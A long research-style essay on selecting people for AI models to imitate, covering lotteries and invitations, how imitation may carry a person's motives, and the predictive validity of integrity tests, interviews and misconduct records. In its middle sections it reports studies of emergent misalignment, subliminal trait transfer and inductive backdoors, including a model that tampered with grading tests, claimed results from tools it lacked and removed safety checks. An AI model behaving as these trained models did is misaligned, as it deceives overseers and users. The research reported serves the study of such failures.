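Inviting people individually makes it easier to apply, since they don't have to find the advertisement or be bold enough to reply. In Uganda, a BRAC officer visited each women's group unannounced and asked every member in private whether she wanted to apply. The advertised pay still affected who said yes, so an invitation doesn't remove self-selection.

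The share of people who accept the offer limits how much self-selection can matter. The table uses the earlier model, in which outside options and taste for control vary equally.

| Share of people who accept | Their average taste for control |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.88 |
| 5% | 1.46 |
| 20% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.14 |

A developer who invites a list of suitable people should make the offer attractive enough that most of them accept, even if that means paying well. If almost everyone accepts, the people who accept can't differ much from those invited. High pay in an open advertisement may attract people who care mainly about money, but only people on the list can respond to an invitation. The list still has to be well chosen, because a list of famous founders will bring in whatever traits made them famous.

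Acceptance rates may be low. Barfort and colleagues invited a random sample of 3,000 students to take a paid 20-minute survey, and only 29% did. Those who took it were younger and more likely to study economics than those who didn't. Agreeing to become a template is a much bigger decision, so a developer should find out how the people who refuse differ from those who accept.

### Drawing lots

A lottery among qualified candidates prevents the most ambitious ones from improving their chances by campaigning or preparing for years. It also removes the advantage that contests give risk takers. In the earlier contest among ten equally good managers, the risk taker won 18% of the time, and a lottery would reduce this to 10%. In the version with four rounds, risk takers made up 41% of the ten finalists, so a lottery in the final round alone would pick a risk taker 41% of the time instead of 58%.

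Choosing by lottery among the top scorers usually sacrifices some skill. If a test measures skill perfectly, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while someone drawn at random from the top 10% averages 1.75. But when luck or risk taking produces the best results, a lottery can pick people with more skill than the top scorers have. In the earlier example where a tenth of people were gamblers, someone with a result of 5 had an expected skill of only 0.51 and was almost certainly a gambler. Someone drawn at random from everyone with a result above 1.5 (about the top 11%) had an expected skill of 1.26 and a 28% chance of being a gambler.

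Lotteries don't correct a bad pool of applicants. If everyone who applies to be a template wants power, so will whoever wins the draw. Drawing lots among all the Zambian applicants would also have produced less able health workers, and probably less prosocial ones, since in Ashraf and colleagues' model the ablest applicants are the most prosocial.

A developer could avoid part of this problem by holding the lottery before anyone applies. She might take a register of all the experienced doctors in a country, remove those below a set standard, and invite a hundred of the rest at random. Doctors don't get onto this list by wanting to be a template, so self-selection occurs only if some of the hundred refuse.

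Drawing lots may also change how people behave once they have the position. Berger, Osterloh, Rost and Ehrmann (2020), in *How to Prevent Leadership Hubris?*, ran a laboratory experiment that compared leaders who had won a competition with leaders chosen by lot or by a mixture of the two. Highly overconfident people showed less hubris when the selection was partly random. This is probably because people who know they were lucky have less reason to think they deserve their power. Leaders in a laboratory have very little power, though, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a real organisation.

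Copies might not show the same modesty. A doctor who knows she was chosen by lottery may stay humble while she is one of many, but she might feel quite differently if she ran a thousand hospitals, as her copies might.

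## What an imitating model learns about a person beyond the skill

Developers who admire a negotiator's results but doubt her character might try to copy only her negotiating, by training a model on recordings of a thousand of her deals. But if they later let the model run a department, it will face situations unlike any of those deals. Its behavior there will depend on what it learned from the deals about the kind of person who made them.

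### An average over possible people

*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) points out that an imitation learner has only the recorded behaviour to learn from, so with too few examples it may reach a situation where it has no guidance. A network trained from scratch on only the deals would have this problem. A language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text by and about people, so it can fill the gap with what it has learned about which traits go together.

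A simple way to describe this is to treat the model's behaviour as an average over hypotheses about who produced the record:

P(action | situation, record) = Σ P(h | record) × P(action | situation, h)

Each hypothesis h says what kind of person produced the record. Its weight, P(h | record), is proportional to how plausible h was beforehand, multiplied by how probable the record would be if h were true. Cohen and colleagues' imitator weights its models of the person this way. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) presents a method that also chooses actions by such an average, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start. Language models don't calculate this sum explicitly, so for them the formula is only a rough guide.

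According to the formula, the model can give more weight to ambition because ambition shows in the record, or because the model already associates it with something else in the record, such as skill. This added weight changes the copy's behavior only in situations where ambitious and unambitious people would act differently.

Suppose the model considers just these two kinds of person and starts with a weight of 20% on "ambitious". The record shows very skilled negotiation. In the text the model learned from, 15% of ambitious people negotiate this well, compared with 10% of unambitious people. The weight on "ambitious" rises to

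0.2 × 0.15 / (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.27

Suppose someone offers the copy permanent control of the whole purchasing department. An ambitious person would accept with probability 0.9 and an unambitious one with probability 0.3. The copy accepts with probability 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.3 = 0.46.

The table's rows differ in the information the model has. In the last two rows, the record also shows whether the negotiator asked for a clause letting her settle later disputes herself. Ambitious people ask for this clause in 40% of deals and unambitious people in 10%.

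| Evidence | Weight on "ambitious" | Chance that the copy accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, equally common in both groups | 20% | 42% |
| Skill, 1.5 times as common among the ambitious | 27% | 46% |
| Skill, 4 times as common among the ambitious | 50% | 60% |
| 1.5 times as common, and she asked for the clause in 3 deals out of 5 | 91% | 85% |
| 1.5 times as common, and she never asked for it in 5 deals | 5% | 33% |

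Five deals that reveal something about ambition matter far more than a mild association between ambition and skill, though a strong association also matters a good deal. An unambitious negotiator would accept the offer 30% of the time, so in most of these cases her copy accepts authority noticeably more often than she would. A narrow record therefore makes it harder to get the faithful imitation that the earlier sections assumed, because it leaves out the occasions when she turned power down along with the signs of bad character.

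Testing the copy on more price negotiations wouldn't reveal the problem, because ambitious and unambitious people haggle over prices in the same way.

The copy's own actions can also count as evidence about the person, because a language model predicts each action from everything before it, including its own earlier actions. After the copy accepts one offer of authority, the weight on "ambitious" rises from 27% to 53%, and the chance that it accepts a second, similar offer rises to 62%. Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids this because it updates its weights only on actions the person chose herself.

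Good traits can get lost as well. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that an imitator that can't see what its teacher sees learns the average of the teacher's actions. In the paper's example, one of several unlocked doors hides a reward of 2 and each of the others hides a penalty of 2. Another door, locked with a code, hides a reward of 1. The teacher knows which unlocked door is the good one and always opens it. If there are three unlocked doors, the imitator opens one at random and loses 0.67 on average, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code.

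A negotiator might walk away from a tenth of her deals because she has privately learned that the other side is cheating its customers. If the record of her deals leaves out what she learned, a model that imitates her will walk away from a tenth of its deals more or less at random. It will learn to haggle as well as she does without learning to refuse deals with people who cheat their customers.

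### Bad habits that spread

The best-known evidence that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior more broadly comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025). The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for coding help, each paired with a reply containing an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the new model's answers were malicious, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

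Two controls help to explain the result. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had asked for, for instance to teach a class on security. In terms of the formula, malicious people are more likely than honest ones to slip flaws into a stranger's code. But both will write flawed code for a teacher who asks, so flawed code written on request is weak evidence of character.

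Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI in eight more domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice told a user who needed quick money to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. In health, mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the answers were wrong, while in code it took three quarters.

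The effect has also appeared in other models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 35% after bad financial advice, and 27% after bad sports advice.

These experiments provide little direct evidence about ambition. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. They deliberately didn't count a mere wish for more power, but they noticed that the models trained on insecure code were more likely than the others to mention a desire for control.

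Human data may also have different effects from the AI-written examples that produced these results. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code published by people, people's wrong answers to maths questions, and a mixed set of faulty or objectionable questions and answers. The models gave malicious answers only as they became incoherent, and with incoherent models excluded, the rate was below 1% for every data set. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to train on people's work, but each data set seems to pool many people's mistakes, most of them presumably honest, so it suggests no particular character. Thousands of deals in which one person misleads her clients would quite strongly suggest that she is dishonest.

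A fault can also spread to related conduct without turning into general malice. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks by tampering with the tests that graded its work. None of its answers to the main set of questions was malicious, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that interfered with its task. By analogy, an AI that imitates a manager who manipulates her performance targets might be pleasant to everybody and still deceive its auditors.

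### Harmless facts that suggest a person

The examples don't have to contain anything bad. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were still the 19th century, for instance by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention.

Researchers trained a model on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and true of many other people, but the trained model answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Together the facts pointed to him, and the model filled in the rest from what it had already learned about him.

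A third experiment used the *Terminator* films, in which the same kind of robot is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. The researchers trained a model only on the protector's benevolent goals. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the killer's goals. Similarly, a copy might behave well in every situation its developers try and still have learned that people like this negotiator behave differently once they are in charge.

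*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeats another of the paper's results with a different model, Qwen3-14B. The training data paired numbers with places, such as 91 with Danzig, the German name for Gdańsk. It contained no nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted.

Copying an ordinary negotiator differs from these cases because a language model's pretraining data contains a great deal about Hitler but nothing about her. The model can fill in the rest of her character only from what it has learned about people like her. If it copies a famous founder, a few of his habits may be enough to make it draw on what journalists, admirers and enemies have written about him.

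### Learned personas

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains these results much as the formula does. It argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, as it learns to predict text. In one example, the model that underlies Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story about David, whose former colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he also wants. David puts his own ambitions first and gives her a lukewarm reference. Later training selects and refines one character, the assistant that users talk to. Each training example makes the assistant more like a character who would respond that way.

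Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them give fewer.

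Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This could matter a great deal when a model imitates successful people. The studies of graduates' careers found that callous people gain power about as often as kind ones, but stories about ruthless tycoons are popular. A model that has absorbed these stories may associate success with ruthlessness more strongly than real careers justify. Its imitation of a kind executive could then be harsher than she is, because the record of her work mostly shows her success and contains little evidence of her kindness.

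*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers an alternative to the persona account, in which harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart rather than moving the assistant towards a harmful one. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. The persona account also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly been surprised by how models generalise.

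### How far a trait spreads

Two studies from late 2026 measure the size of the effect. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and then tested them on others. Let p be the share of answers that show the trait on the training subject and q the share on another subject. They found that

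Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope β shows how readily the trait spreads. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. Training that raises unsafe answers about medicine from 50% to 97.7% then raises unsafe answers about home repairs from 16% to 50%. If β were 0.25, they would reach only 31%.

For each pair of subjects, most of the models followed roughly the same line. Ordinary training choices, such as how long to train, moved a model along the line without changing its slope much, so they reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned in the first place. For unsafe advice, training only the last three of the network's layers (the successive stages through which it processes text) did help. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with this method, compared with 0.63 when the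 researchers trained only the first three layers.

Sycophancy spread almost completely across subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. A model that flattered users on legal questions flattered them about equally often on finance or sport, perhaps because flattery is a way of treating people, whatever the subject. Ambition also concerns how someone deals with other people, so it might spread as easily, but the study didn't measure it.

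Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026) studied how the instructions a model receives during training affect how widely a habit spreads. They trained 120 models on four habits, each under one of 15 instructions, and tested every model under other instructions. Habits learned as "a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned when playing an unusual character tended to stay with that character. The more an instruction changed the model's internal activity from its usual state, the less the habit spread, with average correlations of 0.72 in one family of models and 0.59 in another.

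This suggests training a model on the negotiator's deals under her own label, as in Cohen's scheme of numbered households. Her manner would then be less likely to affect the model's other behavior. But whenever an operator uses the label to get her skill, they will also get any motives the model has associated with her.

Telling an imitating model to behave differently may only partly work. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept every harmful request. When they told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26% of them, whereas the original model accepted none.

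### Traits that pass from model to model

In all of these experiments, the training data contained some hint of the trait. But in *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that traits can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and the researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the results. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

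Cloud and colleagues saw this only when teacher and student started from the same base model. To see why that might matter, suppose a network has two adjustable numbers, u and v. The sequences it writes depend on u + v, while its answers about animals depend on v alone. Researchers give a teacher a preference for cats by raising v by 1, which also shifts its sequences. A student that starts from the same u and v learns to match those sequences by raising each number by 0.5. It therefore picks up half of the teacher's preference for cats, even though the sequences never mention animals. In a different network, the numbers that control sequences may not affect answers about animals.

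Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point isn't necessary but makes a very large difference. They compared students with controls that had learned from a teacher without the preference for the target animal. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students were more likely than any control to name the animal, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When the two models had started from different random values and seen their training text in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points among them.

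A human negotiator and a neural network don't share a starting point, so her ambition is unlikely to reach her copy by this route. The risk comes later, if developers use the copy to train other models. Suppose they delete every deal in which the copy sought authority, then take a new model with the same base as the copy and train it on the remaining deals. The new model could still become more ambitious, and nobody reading those deals would see why.

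It is less clear how well results about favourite animals apply to motives. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that when a teacher loves owls, most experiments can't show whether the student has acquired that preference or only a tendency to mention owls. A student of an ambitious teacher might likewise talk more about power without seeking it.

### Models of real individuals

Several groups have tried to simulate particular people, and most have found it hard to capture how a person differs from the average. The largest tests use a survey in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personalities, abilities and preferences. A model receives one person's answers and predicts how that person will respond to something new. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 72% for such "digital twins". That is 88% of the accuracy achieved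 by predicting people's answers from the ones they gave two weeks earlier.

A model can score well on such tests by guessing what most people would say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that models predicting personality scores often stay close to the population average, so a low average error doesn't show that they have captured the individual. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test by Peng and colleagues. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the digital twins' responses correlated at only 0.20 with those of the real people, and the twins did only modestly better than a model with no information about the individual.

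Wellyanto and colleagues built an imitation of one of the researchers from ten years of his or her private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with two hidden partners and had to pick the real person. When the choice was between the researcher and the system, 13 of 20 correctly picked the researcher. When a friend took the researcher's place and pretended to be him or her, 7 of 10 picked the system. With so few rounds, both results could easily be due to chance. The participants also discussed imaginary emergencies, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, so the game tested whether the system sounded like the person and showed little about whether it shared the person's motives.

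Wellyanto and colleagues describe another study, in which fine-tuning a model on someone's messages captured their everyday style better than letting it look up old messages, but captured their opinions less well. A copy could therefore sound like someone yet disagree with them about things that matter.

Most of these systems were given a person's answers or messages but no further training, so their results may understate what fine-tuning on years of someone's work could achieve. But for now, the weak individual correlations suggest that a copy's character would come mostly from what the model has learned about people of that type. Selecting the person carefully would then help less than a developer hopes, since copies of a modest executive and a domineering one might turn out much alike.

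### Could a model copy the skill without the motive?

None of these researchers trained a model on the work of successful executives and measured its ambition. One can reasonably argue that such training would have no effect on ambition. Most of a negotiator's deals look the same whether she wants power or just enjoys bargaining, so training on them should hardly change the weight the model gives to "ambitious". In the table, a mild association between skill and ambition raised the copy's chance of accepting authority by only four percentage points.

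The controls also support this view. Models trained on secure code or correct advice didn't become malicious, so learning from good work doesn't seem to give a model bad character. Training on people's real mistakes also didn't have much effect in models that stayed coherent.

Training can also separate an ability from a bad habit that comes with it. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that kept a model close to its original persona while it learned by trial and error. Cheating fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Wang and colleagues used just 120 examples of secure code to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

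A model that imitates a narrow technical skill seems unlikely to learn the person's character along with it. A network that has learned only to mark tumours on scans has no concept of a radiologist's ambition. But it is hard to work in negotiation, management or politics for years without showing how one treats other people. A record of a chief executive's decisions will include whom she promoted, whom she overruled and what she kept for herself. Developers could delete those decisions, but that would remove a large part of the skill.

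An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit about 200 experienced negotiators of varying skill and measure each one's taste for control, perhaps with Bartling, Fehr and Herz's method of finding how much money people will give up to keep control of a decision. Everyone would then work through the same simulated deals, none of which offers any authority. The researchers would fine-tune a separate copy of one language model on each person's deals, then put the people and their copies in the same new situations, such as a chance to take over a colleague's budget. With 200 people, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between people's choices and their copies' choices, which is the correlation Peng and colleagues found for digital twins.

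If copies of controlling people took more authority than copies of equally skilled people who were less controlling, the model would have learned individual motives from the deals, and it would be worth screening even people who supply only narrow examples. If copies of skilled negotiators took more authority than copies of mediocre ones who cared about control just as much, the extra ambition would come from the model's own associations with skill, and choosing a more modest negotiator wouldn't remove it. If neither happened, developers could copy a negotiator's skill without worrying much about her character, at least for this kind of work and this model.

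## What integrity tests, personality tests, interviews and records predict

An AI that imitates a person may take on her character along with her skill, so a developer needs to judge her character before choosing her. Psychologists have checked many hiring methods against how people later behaved, and they report each method's validity, which is the correlation between its scores and the behaviour it is meant to predict. A validity of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the scores have no predictive value.

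Most of these studies measure how well a method predicts job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A developer choosing a template cares more about counterproductive work behaviour, meaning conduct that harms an employer or colleagues, such as theft, fraud or bullying. A method that predicts performance well may still predict misconduct badly.

### The instruments

The table describes six kinds of screen, each with an invented example.

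| Instrument | How it works | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Overt integrity test | Asks directly about attitudes to dishonesty, and sometimes about past misdeeds | "Most people would take money from the till if nobody could find out." |
| Personality-based integrity test | Infers likely misconduct from general traits such as reliability | "I finish one job before I start another." |
| Honesty-Humility scale | Measures sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed | "If a shop gave me too much change, I would keep quiet." |
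| Guilt-proneness scale | Describes a private wrong and asks how the person would react | "You scratch a parked car and drive off unseen. How likely are you to regret it?" |
| Structured interview | Asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale | "Tell me about a mistake at work that only you knew about. What did you do?" |
| Background record | Looks for past conduct in the files of courts, regulators or former employers | "Has a client ever won a complaint against her?" |

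Overt integrity tests are based on the theory that dishonest people think dishonesty is common and easy to excuse. Someone who believes everybody steals from work may well say so, even when the test's purpose is obvious.

Personality-based integrity tests are designed to hide their purpose. In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) suspect that these tests all mainly measure conscientiousness (being dependable, careful and responsible), although publishers describe them as measuring many things, from hostility to work ethic. That would limit their use in choosing people for an AI to imitate, because a dependable and careful person can still want to control everyone around her.

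In a structured interview, the scoring matters as much as the questions. For the question in the table, an interviewer might give a candidate one point for hiding the mistake, three for quietly correcting it and five for telling the people it affected. An unstructured interview is closer to an ordinary conversation, so two candidates may answer different questions.

### The dispute over integrity tests

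*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones and colleagues, 1993) pooled 665 validities, covering more than 576,000 data points, and estimated that integrity tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance with a validity of 0.41.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the 0.41 comes from 23 studies that tested job applicants and later compared their scores with supervisors' ratings of their performance. The average correlation in those studies was 0.25, which Ones and colleagues corrected in two steps. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at only about 0.52, and this disagreement lowers the measured correlation between test scores and performance. To correct for it, Ones and colleagues divided 0.25 by the square root of 0.52, which gives 0.35. They then corrected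 for range restriction, which raised the figure to 0.41.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) found a much lower figure in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*. Critics had complained that many of the older studies had weak methods and that much of the evidence was unpublished data from the companies that sell the tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues therefore used only the 104 studies that met professional standards. The validity for job performance was 0.15 after they corrected for unreliable ratings, and 0.18 after they also corrected for range restriction. Validity was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by other researchers.

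That gap looks like bias, since a company has a reason to publicise its good results and leave out the others. But Ones and colleagues replied in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that other explanations are likely. Suppose integrity tests have a validity of 0.30 in shops and 0.10 in offices, whoever runs the study. If publishers did 85% of their studies in shops and other researchers did 10% of theirs there, the average validities would be 0.27 and 0.12 without any bias. Ones and colleagues thought it a serious weakness that Van Iddekinge and colleagues hadn't fully separated overlapping influences of this kind. They also objected that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and included scales that weren't integrity tests.

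The test publishers also replied, in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They argued that the new results confirmed a meaningful link between integrity tests and counterproductive behaviour, and that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had paid too little attention to it. The publishers questioned how the team had coded some statistics, and complained that the analysis left out other kinds of evidence, such as laboratory experiments and studies that track misconduct across a whole workplace over time.

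Harris and colleagues are right that misconduct matters more than performance, at least for choosing templates, but the omitted evidence probably wouldn't have settled much. Ones and colleagues themselves accepted in 1992 that a fall in losses after a company introduces a test isn't convincing evidence by itself that the test predicts individual behavior. The company might have installed cameras in the same month, or new staff might have learned from the test that their employer was watching for theft.

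Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to find out why the two teams disagreed. They compared the teams' results for studies that tested applicants, followed them over time and didn't rely on self-reports. For job performance, each team had about two dozen studies of applicants, covering roughly 7,000 people. The average correlation before corrections was 0.25 for Ones and colleagues and 0.11 for Van Iddekinge and colleagues, so the corrections can't explain the gap. Sackett and Schmitt thought that neither chance nor the rules for excluding studies was likely to explain it either. Neither team had published a full list of the results it used, so nobody could trace the cause.

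Even within one data set, the average validity can depend heavily on how researchers weight the studies. When the 1992 report gave larger studies more weight, the average was 0.31 for studies that followed people over time and 0.37 for studies that measured test scores and performance at the same time. When Ones and colleagues counted every study equally, the figures became 0.43 and 0.23, because each group contained one very large study with an unusual result.

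Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the older estimate as 0.44, took 0.18 from the newer analysis, and averaged them to get 0.31. If either team is right, the true figure is well above or below that average. A developer should probably plan on the lower estimate, because overrating a weak test could mean copying a bad person many times, while underrating a good one would mostly waste some effort on further checks.

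### Predicting misconduct

Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that integrity tests predicted counterproductive behaviour with a validity of 0.32, about twice their validity for job performance. Ones and colleagues had estimated 0.47 in 1992, but with a standard deviation of 0.37 between settings, so an employer using one particular test could not count on a validity close to the average.

The result also depends on how researchers measure misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a validity of 0.42 when people reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when the researchers used employee records and 0.11 when other people reported it. Self-reports probably make the tests look more valid than they are. People who admit faults on an integrity test are also more willing to confess to theft in a survey. If this willingness accounts for a fifth of the variance in both, it produces a correlation of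 0.20 even if the test measures nothing else.

Tests look less accurate than they are when judged against employers' records, because employers don't catch everyone who misbehaves. Suppose a tenth of a shop's staff steal, and test scores correlate 0.30 with who steals. If the shop catches half the thieves at random, the scores will correlate only 0.21 with its records. If it catches one thief in ten, the correlation drops to 0.09. The true validity for misconduct is therefore probably between 0.15 and 0.42, and these studies don't allow a much narrower estimate.

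Counterproductive behaviour can also include lateness, absence and drug use, as well as theft and violence. In studies of applicants that didn't use self-reports, Ones and colleagues found that integrity tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than they predicted theft alone. Some of the tests' apparent success may therefore come from identifying people who turn up late, which hardly matters when choosing a template because her AI copy won't turn up late.

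### Interviews and other methods

The review by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues found that structured interviews are the best predictor of job performance. The table compares their revised validities with the older estimates that psychologists used for many years. The figures come from Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, a summary by a company that recommends its own tests.

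| Method | Older estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Assessment centre (a set of simulated work exercises) | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

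Most of the estimates fell because earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. They measured how far selection had narrowed the scores in studies of applicants and applied the same correction to studies of existing employees. But employers had rarely used the test being studied to choose those employees, so their scores had narrowed much less. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues left out most of these corrections. They accept that some range restriction probably remains, so their figures may be slightly too low.

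Two later papers build on the revision. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers what it means for how employers combine methods, and *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* reconsiders the role of cognitive ability tests.

Validities vary a lot around these averages. Master HR gives a standard deviation of 0.20 for integrity tests, so if their validities follow a bell curve, about 80% of those validities are between 0.05 and 0.57. Part of that spread comes from the unresolved disagreement between the two meta-analyses.

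All the figures in the table are for job performance. A structured interview with a validity of 0.42 may find people who will do the job well and still miss the ones who will abuse it. ghSMART's long career interviews, for instance, gave nearly every executive an A for integrity. Questions about specific events that the interviewer can check with former colleagues might catch more of these people, but the figures in the table don't show whether they would.

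Interviewers and test designers could also ask candidates about imaginary dilemmas. Situational judgement tests do this in writing. Some ask what a person should do and others ask what she would do, and both kinds have a validity of 0.26 for job performance. Knowing the right answer seems to predict good work about as well as claiming one would act on it, but a dishonest person can also know the right answer.

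### Honesty in experiments

Experiments avoid some of the problems with records because the researchers know what the honest choice would be. The Honesty-Humility scale has done well in these tests. It measures one of the six traits in the HEXACO model of personality, which also includes extraversion and conscientiousness. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies with 4,855 participants, most of whom could earn about €5 by lying about a coin toss or die roll that nobody else saw.

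As in the Danish dice game, researchers can't tell who lied, but they can estimate how many people would. If an honest person wins a quarter of the time and 40% of people are willing to lie, 55% will claim a win. About 15 of those 55 percentage points will be honest people who got lucky. An ordinary analysis groups them with the liars and so underestimates how strongly personality predicts lying.

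After allowing for luck, Heck and colleagues found that a one-unit increase in Honesty-Humility on the study's scale was associated with an odds ratio of 0.53 for lying. If 40% of people at one level would lie, about 26% of those one unit higher would. Controlling for age, sex and other personality traits didn't remove the effect. Among the other traits, only agreeableness predicted lying, and it added nothing once the researchers accounted for Honesty-Humility.

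Heck and colleagues found that the effect of Honesty-Humility didn't depend on other traits, including conscientiousness, which some psychologists had expected to restrain people with low scores because conscientious people like rules and order. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that an orderly, hard-working candidate will be honest despite a low Honesty-Humility score.

A screen can only work if dishonesty is partly a stable trait, and a single lie about a die roll can't show that because it might reflect someone's mood that day. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, tested 1,916 people three times over up to three years, using different games and different rewards, including money and the chance to avoid tedious work. In most cases people behaved very consistently, and Honesty-Humility was related both to how often they cheated and to how consistent they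 were. This is good evidence that dishonesty is partly stable.

Guilt-proneness, the tendency to expect to feel bad about doing wrong, also predicts honest behaviour. In *Who Is Trustworthy?*, Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018) gave 401 people recruited online a questionnaire and a trust game. Each participant learned that a partner had passed them $1, which had grown to $2.50, then chose whether to keep it all or return half. Of the most guilt-prone quarter of participants, 65% returned half, compared with 36% of the least guilt-prone quarter.

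In another of their experiments, 399 people had to tell a partner whether a jar held an odd or even amount of money, and they could gain by lying. Of the most guilt-prone quarter, 82% told the truth, compared with 57% of the least guilt-prone quarter. A smaller laboratory study with lottery tickets found a weaker result, 54% compared with 35%, and that difference could be due to chance.

Comparing the top and bottom quarters makes the questionnaire look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out the half of people with middling scores. Across all participants, the correlations in the three experiments were only 0.16 to 0.23. Still, guilt-proneness predicted behaviour better than the other broad personality traits the researchers tested. Levine and colleagues also cite evidence that guilt-prone people work harder and often become effective leaders, so a developer who screens for guilt-proneness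 might not give up much competence.

Guilt-prone people behaved better mainly when they felt responsible for someone else. In an office, such a person may be scrupulous towards colleagues who depend on her. An AI that imitates her might make decisions about a million strangers, and it isn't clear whether she would feel more responsible for them or hardly responsible at all.

### Records of past misconduct

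Records show what people did when something real was at stake. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers all financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of them were repeat offenders. A 2016 version of the paper reported that advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

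A fivefold risk and a validity of 0.15 may be similarly useful, though the fivefold risk sounds far more so. If 1% of advisers commit new misconduct in a given year, and the 7% with a record are five times as likely to do so as the average adviser, the correlation between having a record and new misconduct is only 0.11. Correlations with rare events are usually small, even when the warning sign is serious.

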